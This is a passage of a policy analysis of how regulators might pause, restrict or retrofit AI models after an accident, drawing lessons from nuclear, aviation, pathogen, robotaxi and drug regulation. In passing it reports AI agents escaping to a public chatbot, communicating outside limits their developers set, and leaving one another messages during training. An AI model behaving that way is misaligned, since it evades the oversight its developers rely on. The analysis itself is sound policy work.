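| German reactors, as first ordered | 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| Deepwater drilling, until Salazar lifted the order | 137 days | 5.3 | 11 |
| Deepwater drilling, until the first new permit | 276 days | 10.6 | 21 |
| NRC, until the first low-power licence | 338 days | 13.0 | 26 |
| NRC, until the first full-power licence | 512 days | 19.6 | 39 |
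| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States | 616 days | 23.6 | 47 |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept to the same pace, a three-month halt to all American development would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. A halt as long as the 737 MAX grounding would put Chinese developers ahead.

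Nuclear regulators could take seventeen months because reactor designs barely changed in that time. An AI regulator that took as long would be judging models at least a year out of date. The figures therefore support pauses of weeks or a few months, with the investigators and tests ready beforehand. They don't apply to a pause that China joined, because it would not reduce the lead over China.

### Why a halt to releases alone widens the gap

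The table assumes that all development stops. If the regulator stops only releases, developers can keep training models and using them internally. Suppose a company's best internal model starts 4 points ahead of its best public one. At the older rate of progress, it would be about 9 points ahead after a release pause as long as the drilling moratorium, and nearly 24 points ahead after seventeen months.

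Boeing had a milder version of this problem when it kept building 737 MAXs that it could not deliver. It had about 400 in storage by the time it suspended production in January 2020. Unlike stored planes, unreleased models become more capable and help to build their successors. When the pause ended, the regulator would have to assess a much bigger jump in ability than usual, with no experience of the intermediate models.

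Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

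A release pause still has some value because it keeps a suspect model away from criminals and careless customers and deprives the developer of sales that would help pay for more training. But it is a poor response to an accident that began inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

### The waits that Anthropic proposes and practises

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law under which a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds the next without any human understanding or control. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure. The wait would apply even if no accident had occurred, and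 after an accident an agency could extend it instead of having to create a new pause.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident prompted the delay.

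Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these steps would delay AI development. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Because other research continues in the meantime, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

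*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The paper's explanation is that researchers would lose little, because they could keep working with the last approved AI model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both delays are much shorter than that. The estimates in both analyses depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is weak support. The paper's explanation for the short delay is convincing even without the group's model.

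In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland sees more value in it as practice for a longer wait, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as the race allowed.

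David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, opposes Amodei's plan. In September he argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that he was right about that. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to one that doesn't, and Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company.

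Sacks later objected that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the requirements are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, and that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. This is a reasonable worry about the audits and resident evaluators that Amodei also wants, if Congress sets the threshold too low. It is much less convincing against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models and delay the largest developers most.

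## Rules aimed at one capability

A pause delays every new model, including those without the fault. Once investigators know what went wrong, the regulator can approve most models and restrict only the capability or use that caused the harm. A capability-specific rule is often the most proportionate response, but it works only if someone can define exactly what it forbids.

### How such a rule is built

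The regulator has to name the capability, choose a test for it, set a threshold on that test, and attach a duty or a ban to any model that crosses the threshold. Suppose the concern is breaking into computer networks without human help. Testers could have each new model try to break into a simulated hospital network twenty times. If it got in more than once, the developer could offer the model only to vetted security firms.

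Any part of a rule aimed at one capability can be wrong. If the rule defines the capability too broadly, it covers ordinary programming tools. The simulated network used in the test may be easier to break into than a real one, or the model may recognise the test and hold back. The threshold is partly a guess, since a model that succeeds twice in twenty attempts is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds once. A duty to check customers is useless for an open-weight model. Executive Order 14409 names a capability and has a classified benchmark for it, but provides only for a voluntary review.

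Some laws count the computing power used in training instead of testing capability, because computing power is easier to measure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). The law might not cover an incident involving one of those models, however capable the model was.

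Regulators like capability-specific rules after an accident with a clear cause because they can explain the rules. The judge who blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium objected that officials had not justified stopping so many different rigs. An order that stops only the faulty equipment avoids most of that objection, gives fewer companies a reason to sue and lets customers keep using everything else. It also gives regulators an obvious point at which to lift it, when the company has repaired the fault.

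### The pause on pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability. The dispute over it had begun in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought the work would help prevent a pandemic by showing which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics feared that a leak could cause one.

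Accidents at government laboratories in 2014 made nobody ill, but they gave the critics a chance to press their case. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have handled anthrax that a laboratory had failed to kill. On 1 July workers discovered forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The CDC then disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with deadly H5N1 bird flu.

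None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research. They came from careless handling and bad record-keeping, so the obvious remedy was better handling. Officials had a good reason to go further, because the same carelessness with an enhanced virus could kill far more people. But their rule addressed that fear, which the accidents had revived, and left the causes of the accidents to other measures.

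The pause covered new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Officials also asked researchers to voluntarily stop existing work of this kind. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. A rule that needs exemptions for nearly half the projects it covers is defined too broadly. Some of the MERS researchers, for example, wanted to adapt the virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, to test drugs and vaccines. Making a virus infect a new mammal fits the definition, although few people had this work in mind when they called for a pause.

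The same definition was also too narrow. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used an NIH grant to support work in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause applied. EcoHealth argued that nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people, and NIH let the work continue on condition that it stop if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which a hybrid made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018, and disputed that the result had exceeded the limit. NIH has said that the viruses were too distant genetically to have become the one that causes Covid-19. The episode suggests that a numerical limit may not settle disputes, even when both sides agree on it in advance.

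The pause lasted three years and two months. It was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which no laboratory could bring about, and the government took 19 months to adopt one after its official advisers made their final recommendations. The framework that replaced the pause in December 2017 dropped the list of three viruses. It required a review before the health department funded work likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people, with exceptions for surveillance and vaccine development. The funding agency decided which proposals to send for review, and it sent a handful over the next five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the framework did not explain when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated".

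A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. Until then, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. It also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries deemed to have inadequate oversight. The order covers research on any infectious agent or toxin and defines the danger by a list of outcomes, including resistance to treatment. That summer NIH suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, where studying drug resistance can mean growing resistant bacteria. The White House missed its September deadline for the new policy.

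So officials tried defining the research first by virus and then by outcome. A list of viruses is easy to apply, but the next danger may not be on it. A description of outcomes covers more but requires reviewers to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done. An AI regulator has one advantage, because testers can examine a finished model before its release, whereas virologists can't be sure what an altered virus will do until they have made it. A regulator that licenses training runs would lose that advantage because, like the reviewers of virus research, it would have to predict a model's abilities before the model exists.

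### Why California suspended Cruise but only took Waymo off freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used its permits for driverless cars in two very different ways. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi could not stop in time and came to rest on top of her, according to Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

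On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, but not its permit for testing with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The department said that Cruise had first shown it video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise denied this.

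That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had taken the milder step of halving the company's permitted fleet of 300, according to *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). A smaller fleet should have fewer accidents, but reducing it doesn't change how each car drives. The October suspension had no set length, and Cruise had not returned to driverless service when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

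California's DMV issued a much narrower order against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard" because similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and repairs. The ban covered both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

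The Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, as Waymo pointed out (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order was a good one because the department acted on near misses, after an earlier repair had failed and before any car hit a road worker. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. Most of its service was unaffected, because freeway driving was available in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

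Several things made the narrower order possible. A car's software knows whether it is on a freeway, the company can plan routes that avoid freeways, and any passing driver can see a breach. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that California permits already specify where a company's cars may drive, so the department only had to add a restriction to the existing permit. The department could not have confined Cruise's fault by removing certain roads from its permit, because a car might have to decide what to do after a collision on any street in the city.

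Trust mattered at least as much, because a regulator that leaves most of a service running has to believe the company's account of where the danger lies. The department had concluded that it couldn't rely on Cruise's. An AI developer that conceals incidents should expect the same treatment, because officials who don't know what else has gone wrong have little basis for restricting just one function.

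The Waymo order will last until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo's repairs after May presumably looked effective too, so it would have been better for the department to say what evidence would be enough, such as a set number of simulated or supervised trips past construction zones without an error.

### Hacking and biology in general-purpose models

One capability of a general-purpose model is harder to single out in a rule than freeway driving is. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability fairly directly by giving it a practice network to attack. Biological ability is harder to measure, because nobody will let a model help make a real pathogen as a test. Testers rely instead on exam questions, work with harmless organisms, and comparisons between beginners with and without a model's help.

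In both fields the dangerous ability is built from useful ones. Attacking a program and repairing it both require reading the code and noticing an error its author missed. A model that can explain why a virus won't grow in the laboratory can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The regulator can order developers to remove the ability, or allow it and control who uses it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one lost about a sixth of its improvement and was still far better at hacking. Presumably most of the ability came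 from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The reduction also affects defenders, who need the same skills. And since Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone with the right data can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Controlling use is easier for a hosted model. The developer can block suspicious requests and give approved security firms fuller access. But these blocks sometimes stop legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July attack. They also don't cover a developer's own tests, so a rule about customers would not have prevented the break-in.

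A rule written in August 2026 would probably have focused on hacking. It could miss behaviour like the September escape to a public chatbot or the use of the German wiki in the spring, because a model might do either without scoring well on a test of breaking into networks. In both cases, as in the break-in, agents communicated outside the limits their developer had set, and a rule against doing so would have covered all three. Pathogen regulators took the same step in 2017 when they dropped their list of viruses. It has the same drawback here, because an outcome is harder to test for in advance than a named skill.

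Thresholds also go out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Once every new model passes a test, regulators can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous. A statute should therefore name the outcome it is meant to prevent and leave the test and the passing score to an agency that can revise them every few months.

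### The "precursor" traits in the Sanders-Casar bill

Because single abilities are hard to isolate, some politicians would rather regulate capability as a whole. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

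Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to do either also counts. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

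The bill also bans systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. The libertarian magazine points out that the sponsors' press release attributes both abilities to models already in use.

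Sanders and Casar might answer that they intend this, since they want to stop advanced development anyway. But the pause would end once the new agency had its rules and reviews running, while the ban on precursors is permanent. If the ban already covers today's leading models, the agency could approve very little when the pause ended. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposes the bill for a related reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but objects to a permanent ban that the United States imposes on itself alone.

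The rule lacks a measurable threshold. "Greatly accelerate" could mean a tenth faster or ten times faster, and a chip designer's software arguably accelerates AI research too. Vague wording is tolerable in a law that triggers an inspection, but much less so when a mistake can mean prison. Reason notes that the penalties extend to people who were merely reckless.

In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A narrower bill would be easier to defend, but Casar would still have to say how much of the research an AI may do before the ban applies.

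### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree numerical limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence.

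To measure perplexity, testers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often parts of words.) If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were picking at random from ten words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

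Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it measures general progress without anyone having to guess which ability will cause the next accident. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Testers can measure it after pretraining, before the developer turns the model into an agent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures and quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to measuring computing power, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing power.

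The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it doesn't account for anything after pretraining. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI has measured progress of 14 points a year, so the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress, and the limit would have captured almost none of it.

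Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to closed models, especially once a limit is in force. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers barred from improving pretraining would move their researchers and computers to whatever the rule still allowed.

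That shift is also central to Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and OpenAI's agents first began leaving one another messages during training. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could slow progress and still make models harder to control.

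Developers could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be very high, but it would be almost as useful. They add that perplexity is still harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Pachocki had already conceded that figures from different developers are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit would be worth having but that other ways of slowing development would work better.

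A licensing authority could fix some of this by measuring every developer's models on the same secret text, and by setting a second limit on capability after reinforcement learning. It could then use both limits to keep frontier models from becoming more capable while investigators looked for the cause of an accident. Officials could not tell from either limit whether the model involved was safe to leave running. That depends partly on the safeguards around the model, as OpenAI's rerun of its hacking test showed, and changing those safeguards does not change the model's perplexity.

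## New requirements for models already in use

Capability limits are easiest to apply to models that nobody uses yet, but after an accident, much of the danger may come from models that customers already have. A retroactive requirement can make those models safer without withdrawing them, but the regulator has to change something that people have already bought, built on and obtained permission for.

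### Why regulators exempt old systems

Regulators often exempt existing systems from new standards, a practice called grandfathering. They do so because a company that has built a reactor to the rules in force has a fair complaint when the rules change. Altering a finished plant costs far more than altering a design, and the company's licence gives it rights that a new applicant lacks. Its customers would also suffer if it had to shut down the reactor for the work.

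Applying stricter rules only to new equipment can keep the worst equipment in service longer. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict national limits for new power stations but left most existing ones to looser state rules, which gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants running instead of replacing them.

Age is a poorer guide to danger for AI models. An old model usually has weaker safeguards than a new one, but it is also less capable. The most worrying exemption is for a powerful model released just before the new rule takes effect. Developers who saw the rule coming would have a strong reason to release their models before then.

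### The TMI Action Plan

The NRC applied new requirements to existing reactors after Three Mile Island. In May 1980 it published the TMI Action Plan (NUREG-0660), which turned the inquiries' findings into a programme of work. According to the NRC's *Table III Summary Status All Generic Safety Issues*, the plan had 369 items. Only 84 of them went into NUREG-0737, the list of approved requirements that followed in November. Another 66 led to other rules or guidance, and 144 led to no rules or guidance.

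NUREG-0737 took the form of a letter from the NRC to companies that were running reactors or applying to run them. Its deadlines were staggered. By January 1980, owners already had to have installed an instrument that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, a reading the operators had lacked in 1979. Most of the larger jobs were due in 1981 and 1982.

Many owners missed those dates by years. In *Implementation of the TMI Action Plan*, a status report to the NRC's commissioners, Taylor (1990) counted 19,608 possible tasks at 114 reactors, or 172 per reactor. The NRC removed tasks that did not apply to a particular plant, leaving 13,863, or about 122 per reactor. By December 1990 owners had finished all but 180, and some of those were not due until 1995.

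Many of the 180 unfinished tasks concerned the confusing control rooms that the Kemeny Commission had criticised. Sixty-four were reviews of control-room design, and another 47 concerned a console that shows a plant's vital readings in one place. Redesigning a control room takes longer than fitting a valve indicator because the crew must be retrained and the work has to wait for a shutdown. Taylor attributed many of the delays to owners rescheduling their refuelling outages.

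The count of open tasks also exaggerates the danger. In December 1993 the NRC told Congressman Edward Markey that 61 tasks were still open, but 34 of these were at two Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama that had not run since 1985. By September 1994, after fifteen years of the programme, only 11 of 12,678 tasks were left, according to a memo enclosed with *Oyster Creek Generating Station* (Tosch, 1995), a letter from New Jersey's nuclear safety office.

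The cost is much less clear. Taylor's report tracks tasks and dates but not spending, and utilities' costs were rising for other reasons too. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, compares two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The first took six years from construction permit to operating licence. The second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987, but nearly five of those years had passed before the accident, so the new requirements can't explain the whole difference.

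In a 1981 survey that Longstreth and colleagues cite, plant operators complained that the stream of new orders, technical requirements and reports distracted them from running their reactors safely. Operators had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible, since a crew that has to absorb 122 changes will probably handle some of them badly.

### The backfit rule

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule limiting its own power to impose such requirements. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it could have let the agency weigh cost when deciding what protection the public was owed, and the NRC issued a corrected version in 1988. The current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, works as follows:

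1. Staff decide whether the proposed change is a backfit. It is one if a new rule, or a new reading of an old rule, would make the owner alter a plant, its design or the organisation that runs it. For a reactor with an operating licence, the protection starts on the date of that licence.
2. They check for an exception. One covers changes that bring a plant into line with rules or written promises that already bind it. Another covers whatever is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC may also redefine what counts as adequate.
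3. If no exception applies, they write an analysis. It sets out the purpose of the change, the work involved, the effect on the risk to the public and to workers, and the cost, including lost running time. It also considers whether the change would make the plant more complicated, and whether it suits plants of different ages and designs.
4. The NRC can then require the change only if it would substantially increase overall protection and if that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

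The adequate-protection exception is the most important part. When it applies, the NRC must order the change regardless of cost, although cost can influence which method it prescribes. In urgent cases, the agency can act first and write its reasons afterwards. No number defines "adequate", so after an accident the argument quickly shifts from whether a change is worth the money to whether the plant was adequately safe without it.

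Tosch's enclosure describes two cases that show how the rule treats less urgent matters. In 1987 the NRC asked owners to check old equipment against earthquake standards introduced after the plants were licensed. Applying those standards directly would probably have required impractical rebuilding, so the agency accepted evidence of how similar equipment had survived real earthquakes, supplemented by tests. Even so, the owner of Oyster Creek did not expect to report its results until March 1996. In 1989 the NRC recommended an automatic cut-off for the pumps that feed water to the reactor or its steam generators. Most owners of boiling-water reactors replied that the work wasn't worth the cost, and the NRC's staff agreed.

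Critics thought the agency agreed too readily. In 1985 one of its own commissioners complained that no other regulator had been "so eager to stymie its own ability" to do its job. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes him and reports that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring anything. It also found 76 high-priority improvements that owners had still not made, at 62 or more plants.

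The figure of 33 is weaker evidence than POGO suggests, because investigators can rightly conclude that no change is needed. POGO's stronger example is the sumps that recirculate cooling water after a pipe breaks. The NRC declared the sump problem resolved in the mid-1980s, but it came back four times in the next eleven years. A regulator that closes an issue because of a cost estimate should reopen it when the fault recurs.

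The United States may soon give reactor owners more protection. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that on 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to narrow the grounds on which it can order changes to an approved design during construction. The amendment is modest: the NRC could no longer order a change merely to make reactors more alike. The agency's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commissioners around the end of the year.

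### American and Japanese reactors after Fukushima

The hardest test of the backfit rule came after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. On 12 March 2012, the NRC issued three orders to American plants. One required every plant to keep portable pumps and generators in case it lost all power. Another required more reliable vents on boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, and the third required better gauges in spent-fuel pools. Owners had to comply with the orders on pumps and gauges by the end of 2016 at the latest.

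The NRC based the first two orders on adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. For the pool gauges, it exempted itself from the backfit rule. A fourth proposal did have to pass a cost-benefit test. Late in 2012 the staff recommended filters on the vents to trap radioactive material during a meltdown. They calculated that the measurable benefits alone did not justify the cost, so they relied partly on benefits they could not put into dollars. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

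Japan made owners prove that their reactors met new safety standards before restarting them. A 2012 law applied the standards to old reactors as well as new ones, and they took effect in July 2013. The first reactor to restart under them, Sendai 1, did so in August 2015. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident, 14 had restarted by the end of 2024 and 21 had closed for good, ten of them at the two Fukushima plants. Local opposition and court cases account for some of the delay.

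Japan's regulator also enforced its deadlines. It gave owners five extra years to build a backup control centre that could survive a terrorist attack, and the Sendai 1 reactor had to shut down in March 2020 because its owner was late. An AI regulator that copied the Japanese approach would take every existing model off the market until it met the new requirements. Hospitals and businesses that relied on those models would be in the same position as Japan's electricity customers, who paid for imported fuel while the reactors were shut down.

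### Airworthiness directives

Aviation has the fastest of these systems. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that probably exists in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies the aircraft affected, the work required and the time allowed, in days, flying hours or landings. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft after the deadline without doing the work breaks the law on every flight. An owner can propose another repair that gives the same level of safety.

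On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until their owners had inspected them. It approved the inspection method on 24 January, and the first planes returned to service two days later.

A directive is quick because it addresses a known fault in a known list of aircraft. Broader improvements take far longer. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in July 1996, killing 230 people, the FAA took twelve years to issue a general rule to make fuel tanks less flammable, and gave airlines until the end of 2017 to finish modifying their existing aircraft. That rule had to cover many designs, and airlines disputed whether it was worth the cost.

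AI developers could receive the equivalent of a directive for a fault in shared test software or one family of models. A directive against "models that might deceive their developers" would be more like the fuel-tank rule, because nobody could list the affected models or describe a repair.

### The review of old drugs after 1962

Until October 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed the law after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, including those approved since 1938.

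The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not assess thousands of products by itself, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The academy's specialist panels graded the manufacturers' claims over the next three years. The FDA took much longer to act on those grades, because companies could contest a withdrawal. In 1972 a court ordered the agency to speed up. By 1984 it had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, and had yet to decide on 167.

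Nearly a third of the medicines failed a test that the law had imposed 22 years earlier, and many had stayed on sale for much of that time. The review rightly put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, but a company with a weak product benefited from every month of delay.

A review on that timetable would be of little use for AI. Developers often replace a commercial model within a year or two, so most hosted models would be gone before the regulator reached them, while open-weight copies would remain. The regulator would do better to sort the models by risk in the first fortnight and set an early date by which any high-risk model must pass an assessment or lose the function in question.

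### What a developer can change after release

A developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once, without waiting for an equivalent of a nuclear reactor's refuelling outage. Open-weight models are much harder to change, as the table shows for each measure.

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can add them for everyone | A company that runs the model for others can add them. Someone with a private copy can leave them off |
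| Monitoring | The developer can scan use, at some cost in computing and privacy | Possible only where a hosting company sees the traffic |
| User checks | The developer can demand identification from existing customers as well as new ones | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| Access limits | The developer can switch off the tools it supplies, but customers may connect their own | The person running the copy decides |
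| Further training | The developer can replace the model with a retrained version | The developer can publish a safer version, and users can ignore it |
| Retirement | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can only stop distributing and supporting it |

Many customers use open-weight models through cloud companies instead of running their own copies. A regulator could require those companies to filter and monitor the models they serve. This would give ordinary businesses most of the protection, although determined criminals would keep private copies.

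Even with a hosted model, a developer can't take back the model's explanation of a flaw once someone has seen it, or retrain another company's model that was trained on the hosted model's answers. It also can't easily remove one piece of knowledge from the weights. Further training may suppress a behaviour in tests but leave it intact elsewhere, or change something that customers rely on. The NRC has to consider in its analysis whether a modification would make a plant more complicated and so less safe, and an AI regulator should ask the same about retraining. Filters and monitoring are better suited to an early deadline because the developer can remove them if they cause trouble.

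### The EU's extra time for older models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that put a model on the European market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI therefore gets the extra two years for GPT-4o, released in 2024, but not for GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off.

As of December 2026, an older model could be involved in a serious accident in Europe before its developer has to meet the Act's reporting and risk-reduction duties for that model. Those duties will apply to older models in eight months, and the delay matters less as developers retire them. Under the Commission's guidance, developers also need not retrain an older model, or make it unlearn something, where that is impossible. This exception is sensible, and developers can still use filters and monitoring.

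The Act's rules are looser for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. A system put on the market before the duties for such systems begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. The exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old systems, much as the Clean Air Act discouraged upgrades to old coal plants.

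### A cost-benefit test for monitoring

Suppose an AI regulator had its own version of the backfit rule and wanted the developer of a popular hosted model to monitor all its agents. All the inputs in this example are invented except the amount of extra computing, which follows OpenAI's estimate of about a fifth for its internal monitoring.

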